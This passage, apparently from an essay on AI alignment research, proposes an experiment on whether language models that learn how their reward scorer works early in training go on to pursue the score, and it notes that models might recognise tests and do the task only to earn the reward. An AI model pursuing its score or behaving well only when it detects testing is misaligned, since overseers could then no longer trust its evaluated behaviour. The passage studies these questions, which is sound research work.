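A second experiment could address Turner and Demski's disagreement about timing. Researchers would give several copies of a model the same tasks and the same documents explaining how its scorer works, but some copies would receive the documents before reinforcement learning and others halfway through. If the copies that received them early pursued the score much more strongly, that would support Turner's and Byrnes's view that the first goal a model acquires tends to persist. If all the copies ended up alike, that would support Demski's doubts.

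Both experiments would need situations that the models couldn't distinguish from ordinary work. A model that pursued a high score and recognized the test might finish the task only because it predicted that the researchers would reward that choice.
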